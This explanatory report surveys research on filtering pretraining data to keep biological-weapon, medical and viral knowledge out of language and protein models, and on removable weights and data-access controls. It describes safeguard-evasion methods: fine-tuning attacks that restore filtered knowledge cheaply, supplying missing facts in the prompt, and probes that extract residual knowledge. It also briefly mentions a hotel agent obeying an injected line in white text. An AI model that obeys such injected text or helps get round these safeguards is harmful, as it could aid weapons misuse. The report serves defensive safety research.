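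The second stage used a classifier to check the flagged documents. The team trained this classifier, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish text related to biological threats from ordinary biology and other subjects. It estimated the probability that each document was unsafe, and the software removed documents that scored above a threshold. The classifier had to process only about one document in twelve because the word list had already cleared the rest. This took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training.

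Removing documents leaves less text, and a smaller share of it is about science. In one version of the data, the team made up for this by adding documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, such as the flu advice in this example. The filtered models also trained on a little of their data twice, to match the number of tokens used for an unfiltered model.

The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining text. Starting from an existing model would defeat the purpose, because its weights might already contain the knowledge. The researchers also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data so they could tell what the filter had changed.

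A developer can make the filter stricter by leaving out the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter used only the word list and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining data and 9.36% of the midtraining data. Their weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier to keep some of the flagged midtraining documents, so it removed only 4.96% of the midtraining data.

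### Missed documents and lost science

The threshold decides which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose that 100,000 documents include 1,000 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones about biology and chemistry. An imperfect classifier might give these results:

| Remove documents that score above | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless science documents removed | Share of removed documents that are dangerous |
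|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,500 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6,000 | 14% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about four harmless documents for each additional dangerous one. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes 50 harmless documents for each additional dangerous one, because the dangerous documents that remain are those that look most like ordinary science. Missing a few can still matter, since the same fact may appear in several dangerous documents.

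Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy in one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous, and R is recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes. The three thresholds in the table have F1 scores of 0.67, 0.53 and 0.25, so a developer who wanted the highest score would choose the 0.9 threshold and miss 400 dangerous documents. F1 penalizes a missed weapons recipe and a discarded textbook page equally. Few developers would consider those errors equally bad, so they have to decide how much harmless scientific text they are willing to remove.

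The score also depends on what share of the test documents are dangerous. If half are, a classifier will look more precise than it would on the web, where dangerous documents are rare.

### Six classifiers at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their study, which Anthropic published in August 2025, covers very cheap methods and very expensive ones:

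| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small model has learned from labelled harmful and harmless documents | Moderate |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with a written definition of harmful content | High |
| Prediction gap, fine-tuned | A model trained on weapons text predicts the document much better than the original model does | High |
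| Prediction gap, prompted | The same comparison, with a model that has weapons text in its prompt | High |
| FastText | A simple program looks at which words and pairs of words occur | Low |
| Named entities | Software measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur | Lowest |

The team had no labelled data to test these classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to science questions from MMLU. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came close, at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team built their filter on the fine-tuned classifier.

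Chen and colleagues also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step. The resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had scored highest in the earlier test. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. This is a good reason to judge a filter by the model it produces rather than by the classifier's score.

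With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The absolute change was 2.9 percentage points. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't have the answer, the share of questions it answered without guessing fell from about 11.6% to about 7.7%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the relative reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

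Filtering therefore removed some knowledge, but the model had little of it even without filtering. The experiment can't show whether filtering would make a model safe if it would otherwise answer most of the questions correctly. The team found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless ability, including chemistry and biology, where an overly strict filter did the most damage. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, because the team drew the filtered one from a larger pool. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

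### What filtered models know, and how hard it is to teach them

O'Brien and colleagues ran that test with models that had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. These were base models, without the post-training that makes a chatbot.

The ordinary version of WMDP was too easy to game. Always picking the longest answer to its biology questions scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. The researchers made two stricter versions. One keeps the multiple-choice format but drops every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other shows the model no options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

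The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test, which gave no answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that resembles RMU. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to turn the model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original direction.

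| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without options | Near chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
| Multiple-choice questions | Some knowledge left | Less knowledge left |
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| Passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
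| Fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The fine-tuning attack trained the models on the WMDP documents twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models' greater resistance is what one would expect if they really lacked the knowledge, because an attacker would then have to teach it rather than uncover it. For a fair relearning test, researchers need a model that was never trained on the harmful text, and a filtered model comes close to that.

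The attack was small in absolute terms, though. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 300 million tokens, equal to about 0.05% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible for unpublished or scattered knowledge, but less reassuring if the attacker can download the relevant papers.

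Teaching the models false biology did not help. The researchers had Claude rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the rewritten versions into the midtraining data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right.

### Facts in the prompt

Filtering failed most clearly when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could understand text and had kept their general knowledge of biology.

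Circuit breaking stopped this, and a model with both safeguards withstood more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book question.

Whether the failure matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. That argument holds when the answer is a sentence in an abstract, but it is weaker when an agent finds 50 papers by itself, works out which ones agree and explains them to someone who couldn't have understood them.

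### Why filtering works for facts and not for manners

Filtering seemed to do harm in some studies of toxic text. Maini and colleagues' model complied with more harmful requests when they pretrained it only on safe documents, and a model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of Maini and colleagues' filtered model and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

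How well filtering works may depend on what it is meant to prevent. A model needs no precise information to be rude or to try to help with a crime, and it can pick up both habits from countless ordinary documents, so it can still compose insults after existing ones are removed from its training data. A laboratory technique is precise, and only a small part of the training data describes it, so removing that part leaves the model without the technique.

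This fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same training data and comparing the effects. If it is right, a developer's filter would help the hotel little, because its agent needed no special knowledge to obey a line in white text.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document. A household manual's page about poisonous gas might also explain how to clean an oven, and a long article on farming might contain one dangerous paragraph. Short passages that the filter keeps can teach a model more than one might expect. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but a few of them quoted French, and the model learned basic French.

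Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small for a useful test on weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. One method, masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The hotel could do the same with the malicious email in its log. The other method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

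To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in another model's activity that responded to medical text. They then used those labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

At every threshold compared, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked about common health problems, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

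Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

These large factors in computation correspond to smaller differences in performance, because prediction improves slowly as computation increases. If the loss on medical text were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a factor of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a factor of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher. The computation used to train the unfiltered models also varied by only about a factor of 100, so the 7,000 seems to rest on extending the trend to models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained, and it is less well supported than the trend's direction.

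Document filters did worse in their fine-tuning test than in O'Brien and colleagues'. They measured how much medical text a model had to be trained on before it matched the unfiltered model. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the largest models needed 13 times as much text after token removal, three times as much after masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Medicine comes up in so many documents that a document filter may leave more of it behind than it would of a rarer subject. The two teams also used different measures of recovery, so the results don't contradict each other.

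Even a small increase in classifier errors made filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the filtering threshold and training a larger model, but the model then does somewhat worse on everything.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise a question it should decline. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused medical ones twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions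 almost as often as medical ones.

The proposed explanation is that removing medical tokens from the training data leaves medical words unfamiliar to the model, and it can easily learn to recognize unfamiliar words. Toxic language doesn't become unfamiliar in the same way, because insults consist largely of words that also occur in harmless text. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could hardly teach them to discuss one and refuse the other.

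This partly answers the objection that an ignorant model can't protect itself, because the model can learn to decline a whole subject it doesn't know. The experiment doesn't show that the model could spot a dangerous request in a subject it partly knows, which is the usual situation with dual-use biology.

### The dispute over whether filtering is worth it

Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works at Anthropic on safeguards against misuse, explained publicly why the company had decided filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering has an advantage few other safeguards share. If a model doesn't know how to make a weapon, it matters much less whether someone bypasses its refusals or steals its weights.

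But he reported that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and to work it would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering such data, but did not think it gave enough assurance.

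Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that he was glad to have the account but that it lacked details other researchers would need to judge it. Wei had not said how good the filter was, how much harmless knowledge the model lost for a given loss of dangerous knowledge, or whether the tests resembled exams or practical work. It was also unclear which conclusions came from full experiments and which were extrapolations.

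O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his own project, adding more text on general biology had made up for most of the harmless knowledge that the model would otherwise have lost through filtering. If Anthropic did not do something similar, it may have overestimated how much filtering reduces a model's scientific knowledge.

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Chen and colleagues' reduction of 2.9 points is consistent with Wei's claim that narrow filtering does little, though Chen's group was much more optimistic about such filtering. The more impressive results come from broader filters. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discarded about one document in twelve, and Rathi and Radford tried to remove the whole of medicine, which no company would do when training a general assistant. Neither study shows that a narrow filter can make a capable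 model safe.

O'Brien can challenge Wei's estimate of how much useful knowledge filtering removes by pointing to filtered models that kept most of their college-level biology knowledge. But those models were small, and MMLU tests textbook knowledge. A filtered model could keep its MMLU score and still be less useful to a virologist. Experts would need to try filtered and unfiltered models on real research problems to find out how much scientific knowledge was lost.

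Larger models might also work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights, but they accept that this trend could reverse in models that learn a subject from the few samples a filter misses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the trend some further support. It describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that confines knowledge of each dual-use subject to a removable part of the weights. Removing that part worked about as well as filtering at seven sizes up to five billion weights, and had a greater effect in larger models. These experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do.

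### When the model can search

Tools raise a harder problem, because even a perfect filter controls only what is in the weights. An agent with web search can add the missing facts to its prompt, and the open-book test suggests that it will understand them. The developer must then control what the agent looks up and what it passes on. The argument goes that the filter adds nothing at that point, because it is unnecessary if those controls work and the agent can get around it if they fail.

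The first half of that argument assumes that the controls rarely fail. Wei prefers Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's detectors for attempts to get dangerous information out of a model, because the company can update them quickly when new attacks appear and adapt them to other threats. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a newer version, accepts that no defence is perfectly robust. When the detectors miss an attempt, it still matters whether the model can answer at once or has to find and combine the information first.

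Rathi and Radford add that a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives detectors more text to examine. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. A useful experiment would give filtered and unfiltered versions of the same agent a search tool and a harmless laboratory problem as difficult as a dangerous one. If the filtered agent took only slightly longer, Wei's objection would be largely right. If it often chose the wrong papers or misunderstood them, filtering would still provide some protection when an agent has tools.

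The comparison is different for an open-weight model, because a developer can't make users run its detectors. O'Brien replied to Wei mainly that filtering is one of the few measures that still has an effect after release. Users can also give such a model a search tool, so filtering mainly protects against the use of facts that are hard to find or combine. For a closed model, filtering is one safeguard among several, and its drawbacks for scientists matter more. A developer could reduce those drawbacks by training a separate model for vetted users, although Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" partly because each additional version requires its own training run.

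### What developers say about their filters

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to the model card, as reported in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model.

Anthropic describes its practice in more general terms. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for training data, including deduplication and classification. Its *Transparency Hub* uses nearly the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Classification could mean searching for text about weapons, but it could also mean removing spam or badly written pages.

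Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Any filtering of the model's training data had therefore not been enough to exclude that risk.

In its post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group behind the study of the same name, complains that none of the developers who report filtering for safety describe how they do it. O'Brien and colleagues add that none gives precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. A researcher told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

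Developers also have a safety reason for some secrecy, because a list of everything a good filter removed would be a convenient collection of dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their list but released their code and models. A developer could still publish the share of documents removed, what replaced them, and the model's scores with and without the filter. This information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and it would let outsiders check claims such as Wei's.

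## Filtering data for biological models

Developers of protein and genome models also filter their training data, and some of them say what they left out. These models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. DNA is written with four letters. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by filling in hidden amino acids. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA, predicts each letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training the model on 9 trillion DNA base pairs.

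Nobody tells the model what a protein does. But organisms with badly broken proteins tend to die out, so the sequences found in nature are mostly ones that work, and a model that predicts them well has picked up something about which changes a protein can tolerate. Suppose a model gives the usual amino acid at one point in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, a probability of 0.6, and gives a replacement 0.03. The mutation's score is

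ln(0.03 / 0.6) ≈ −3.0

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. To check such scores, researchers rank many mutations by score and compare that ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Arc Institute's paper *Evo 2* describes how scientists use the model of the same name to identify mutations that cause disease. They have also used it to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that a model with the same capabilities for human viruses could help someone make such a virus more dangerous.

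### Why these models are a hard test

A genome model returns sequences and scores, not conversation, so developers have no obvious way to train it to refuse. They therefore rely mainly on filtering the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that biological models are also smaller than leading AI systems, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. For example, NVIDIA lists Evo 2 at 7 billion and 40 billion weights, and anyone can download it.

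Many biological models are less open than this. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports open weights for only about 23% of the 1,196 models in its database. But about one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, so many later models can be built from a single open model.

The data that developers remove usually stay in public databases. An attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find and assemble suitable documents, whereas biologists have already collected and sorted viral sequences for their research. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice, filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but doesn't block it.

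### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Evo 2's developers kept bacteriophage genomes in its training data but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3, a successor to ESM-2, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version. Both models did worse on viruses as a result, but ESM3's predictions for other proteins barely worsened.

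Open release also has benefits. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that has since recruited the ESM team, released newer open models in 2026. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026), one of them designed proteins that attached to five disease targets in laboratory tests.

It is hard to tell from Evo 2 alone how much a filter achieves, because no version of the model was trained on the excluded viruses. An earlier study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, examined how well Evo 2's filter withstands fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues report that the study found improvements in some dual-use abilities, but these can't be compared with the abilities of an unfiltered Evo 2.

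### The same models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, supplied the missing comparison in October 2026. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. At each size, one model trained on everything and others on data with viral proteins removed. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did:

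| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the average loss on these proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the right amino acid about 15% less probability than the unfiltered model. The narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102, or about 10% less probability, although the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size.

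Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models because larger unfiltered models performed better on them. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models' rank correlation with measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23. Filtered models therefore still improve on viral proteins as they grow, but more slowly. This agrees with the trend Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

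The filter also affected viral families unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss of skill at predicting hidden amino acids. In the mutation tests, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342 on six sets of measurements, which accounts for a little over half of the average drop of 0.124 across all 31 viral sets. Retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident of any drop, and the family that includes influenza showed almost none.

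The unfiltered model did best on retroviruses, so removing them from the training data reduced its performance most. Where an unfiltered ESM-2 model already does poorly on a virus, filtering can't make it much worse, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model that was better at viruses. ESM-2 does poorly on viruses compared with other protein models. The team also trained each model only once, and for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so the study may understate it.

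### Restoring the lost ability for under 80 dollars

Further training on the removed proteins brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' average performance on both hidden amino acids and mutations. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids cost the most. It took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or 47 to 79 US dollars at 4 dollars an hour. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

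By this measure, filtered language models are no better protected. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost about 50 dollars. Neither price includes finding and preparing the data, so the practical difference between the two cases probably lies more in that work than in the computation.

It is less clear whether larger models would be harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to relearn medicine, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of data.

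Suppose restoring a model with 30 times as many weights takes 50 times as much computation. If the larger model trained on the same amount of data as the small one, its pretraining took about 30 times the computation, so recovery takes a share of pretraining computation that is two-thirds higher. If it trained on 30 times as much data, its pretraining took about 900 times the computation, and the share falls to an eighteenth of the small model's.

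The trend among protein models is also uncertain for the largest models. The computation needed for recovery rose by a factor of 3.0 to 5.9 from 650 million to 3 billion weights. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation in the larger model, so the number of tokens needed may have risen or fallen. The absolute cost rose with size, and this matters more to a defender than the share does. But it would have to rise far above 79 dollars to stop a determined group.

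### What was still inside Evo 2

A filtered model may also contain more knowledge of the excluded subject than its ordinary output suggests. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in the smaller version of Evo 2. Their test, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the genomes of human viruses, the effects of mutations in those viruses, and the deadliness of influenza strains in mice.

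The ability to predict genomes returned fastest. After less than an hour of further training on one chip, Evo 2 predicted the genomes of a virus species absent from its training data about as well as harmless DNA, because the data now included close relatives of that species. It did less well on more distant relatives. In one test it improved by about 20% but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it showed no significant improvement. Predicting the effects of mutations took about 29 chip-hours of training, which raised the rank correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, near the level of an ESM-2 model that had trained on viruses.

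The researchers then trained probes to predict the laboratory measurements from Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model's weights. For mutations, the probes achieved a correlation of 0.159, almost as high as after the further training. For influenza in mice, the best probe reached 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter.

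The team's own control experiment weakens this conclusion somewhat. A probe learns from the measurements used to train it, so it can do fairly well even on a model that contains no information about viruses. The team also tried probes on a Llama language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. The reported margins imply that Llama scored about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on influenza. Evo 2's activity clearly adds to the scores, but more than half of each score might come from the probe's own training.

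Evo 2 may be adding information about general biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering harmed predictions of how well a mutated virus thrives more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. A protein's stability depends on chemistry that viruses share with other organisms, so a model can learn much of it from permitted data. If the information Evo 2 adds is of this general kind, a stricter virus filter would not remove it, just as unlearning a fact fails when the remaining facts imply it.

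All these abilities are still weak. A rank correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in rank order. In a summary of the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 "far too low for reliable malicious use". They also note that the influenza result may not apply to other viruses.

### Restricting new data

If recovery is easy because the data are public, governments could limit the publication of the most sensitive data. A paper in *Science* proposed this in February 2026. According to Newsmax, the paper compares the idea to the rules that let researchers study private health records without making them public, and would restrict only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

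Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels. They sort data by what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
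| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than the natural forms | Advance screening |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. An independent board would write the rules, which would also bind privately funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Governments would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

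This resembles the case for keeping attack records in a controlled store instead of in a model's weights. The hotel can restrict access to its log before anyone else has a copy, but governments can do this only for unpublished pathogen data.

### Does it solve the recovery problem?

Keeping new data in a secure environment could prevent attackers from fine-tuning a model to gain abilities that depend on that data. The ESM-2 study offers some support, because its narrower filters mainly affected the virus families they removed, so models did not easily make up for missing data by learning from other families. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would make releasing models openly less worrying.

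However, the scheme would not have changed the result of either experiment, because both teams used public data and it covers only newly created data. Axios notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once they reach the open web. Removing old entries from the main databases would leave other copies in circulation, along with open models already trained on them.

Restricting a new genome may also achieve little when its close relatives are public, since Evo 2 could make predictions about an unfamiliar species after training on related ones. Controls look more useful for laboratory results that link specific changes in a virus to its behaviour. These results are expensive to produce, and Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they contribute most to dangerous abilities. But the researchers acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive, and that the levels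 would need revision if models can generalise far enough from such data.

The evidence on this assumption is mixed. The low correlations suggest that current models can't predict much from sequences alone, but better models may do so more accurately. Permitted laboratory data can also help. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed better.

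The controls would also have to work almost everywhere. One leak, or one country that publishes what others restrict, could make a dataset permanently public. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding so that small laboratories can comply.

Researchers could test the main assumption on bacteriophages, which don't infect people. They would train one model on phage sequences alone and another on the same sequences plus laboratory measurements, then give the first model as much further training on public data as an attacker could afford. If the first model then performed about as well as the second, restricting the measurements would add little protection. If it still performed much worse, there would be a good case for controlling new measurements of dangerous viruses before anyone publishes them.

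## Keeping threat knowledge available to defenders

Vaccine designers need some of the virus data that governments might restrict, and the people who maintain the hotel's agent need to see the email that fooled it. A developer who keeps such knowledge out of the model that everybody uses has to put it somewhere else. It can go into a removable part of the weights, a separate model for approved users, a detector, or a searchable store outside any model.

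| Where the knowledge sits | Who can reach it | How fast the developer can update it | How the developer can delete it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable weights | Users for whom the developer leaves them switched on | Slowly, with more training | Set the weights to zero | Some knowledge ends up in the shared weights, or someone trains it back in |
| Separate model | Approved users | Slowly, with more training | Withdraw the model | An approved user misuses it, or someone steals an account or the weights |
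| Detector | Nobody directly, since it returns only a decision | Within weeks, by retraining | Retrain it without the examples | It misses disguised requests and blocks legitimate ones |
| Searchable store | People and agents with permission to search | Within minutes | Delete the entry and its copies | Entries leak, or an attacker finds the same text elsewhere |

The right choice depends partly on how quickly the knowledge changes. The basic biology of a virus stays much the same for years, so updating it slowly does little harm, but a collection of malicious emails may need new entries every day.

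### Weights that a developer can cut out

With removable weights, developers try to get both a general model and a version for specialists from one training run. Maiwald and colleagues also point out this advantage over filtering. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a dangerous subject, steers what the model learns about the subject into that part, and switches that part off for most users.

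The steering takes place in the backward half of each training step, when the software works back from the loss to find how each unit in the network contributed to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply this signal by a factor α wherever they want to control it:

signal at v = sum over u of α(v,u) × (signal at u) × (effect of v on u)

v is a unit, and the sum covers every unit u that receives v's output. The developer sets α according to the label on the text. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Where α = 0, the signal stops, and whatever lies behind that point learns nothing from it. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network helps predict a sentence about viruses, but only the reserved part learns from it.

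Cloud and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights. They treated every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, 20% of the data, as forbidden. When they labelled only some of these stories, cutting out the reserved units removed more of the forbidden knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they had steered. When they labelled all of the forbidden stories, filtering resisted retraining best, and the new method did only about as well as RMU after the team adjusted for the general damage.

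They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, steering just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza". Removing the reserved units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the model gave the right token about 17% less probability in virology and 3% less elsewhere. The virology knowledge had clearly collected in the reserved units, but a 17% reduction is too small to prevent misuse.

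Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the rule stricter. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes the gradient for every weight as usual and then discards the part that belongs to the shared weights. For a text u with a dangerous label:

θ_removable(new) = θ_removable(old) + η ∇ log p(u)

θ_shared(new) = θ_shared(old)

The software temporarily sets the removable weights to zero while the model processes text labeled safe, which trains the shared weights to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero, and may also keep a second copy of the model with them intact.

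### Why missed documents do less damage

The main reason to prefer removable weights to filtering is that labels are uncertain. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous biology, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter has to either discard the flagged documents or leave them in the training data. With removable weights, most of what the model learns from an unlabelled dangerous document may still be stored in the weights that the developer later removes.

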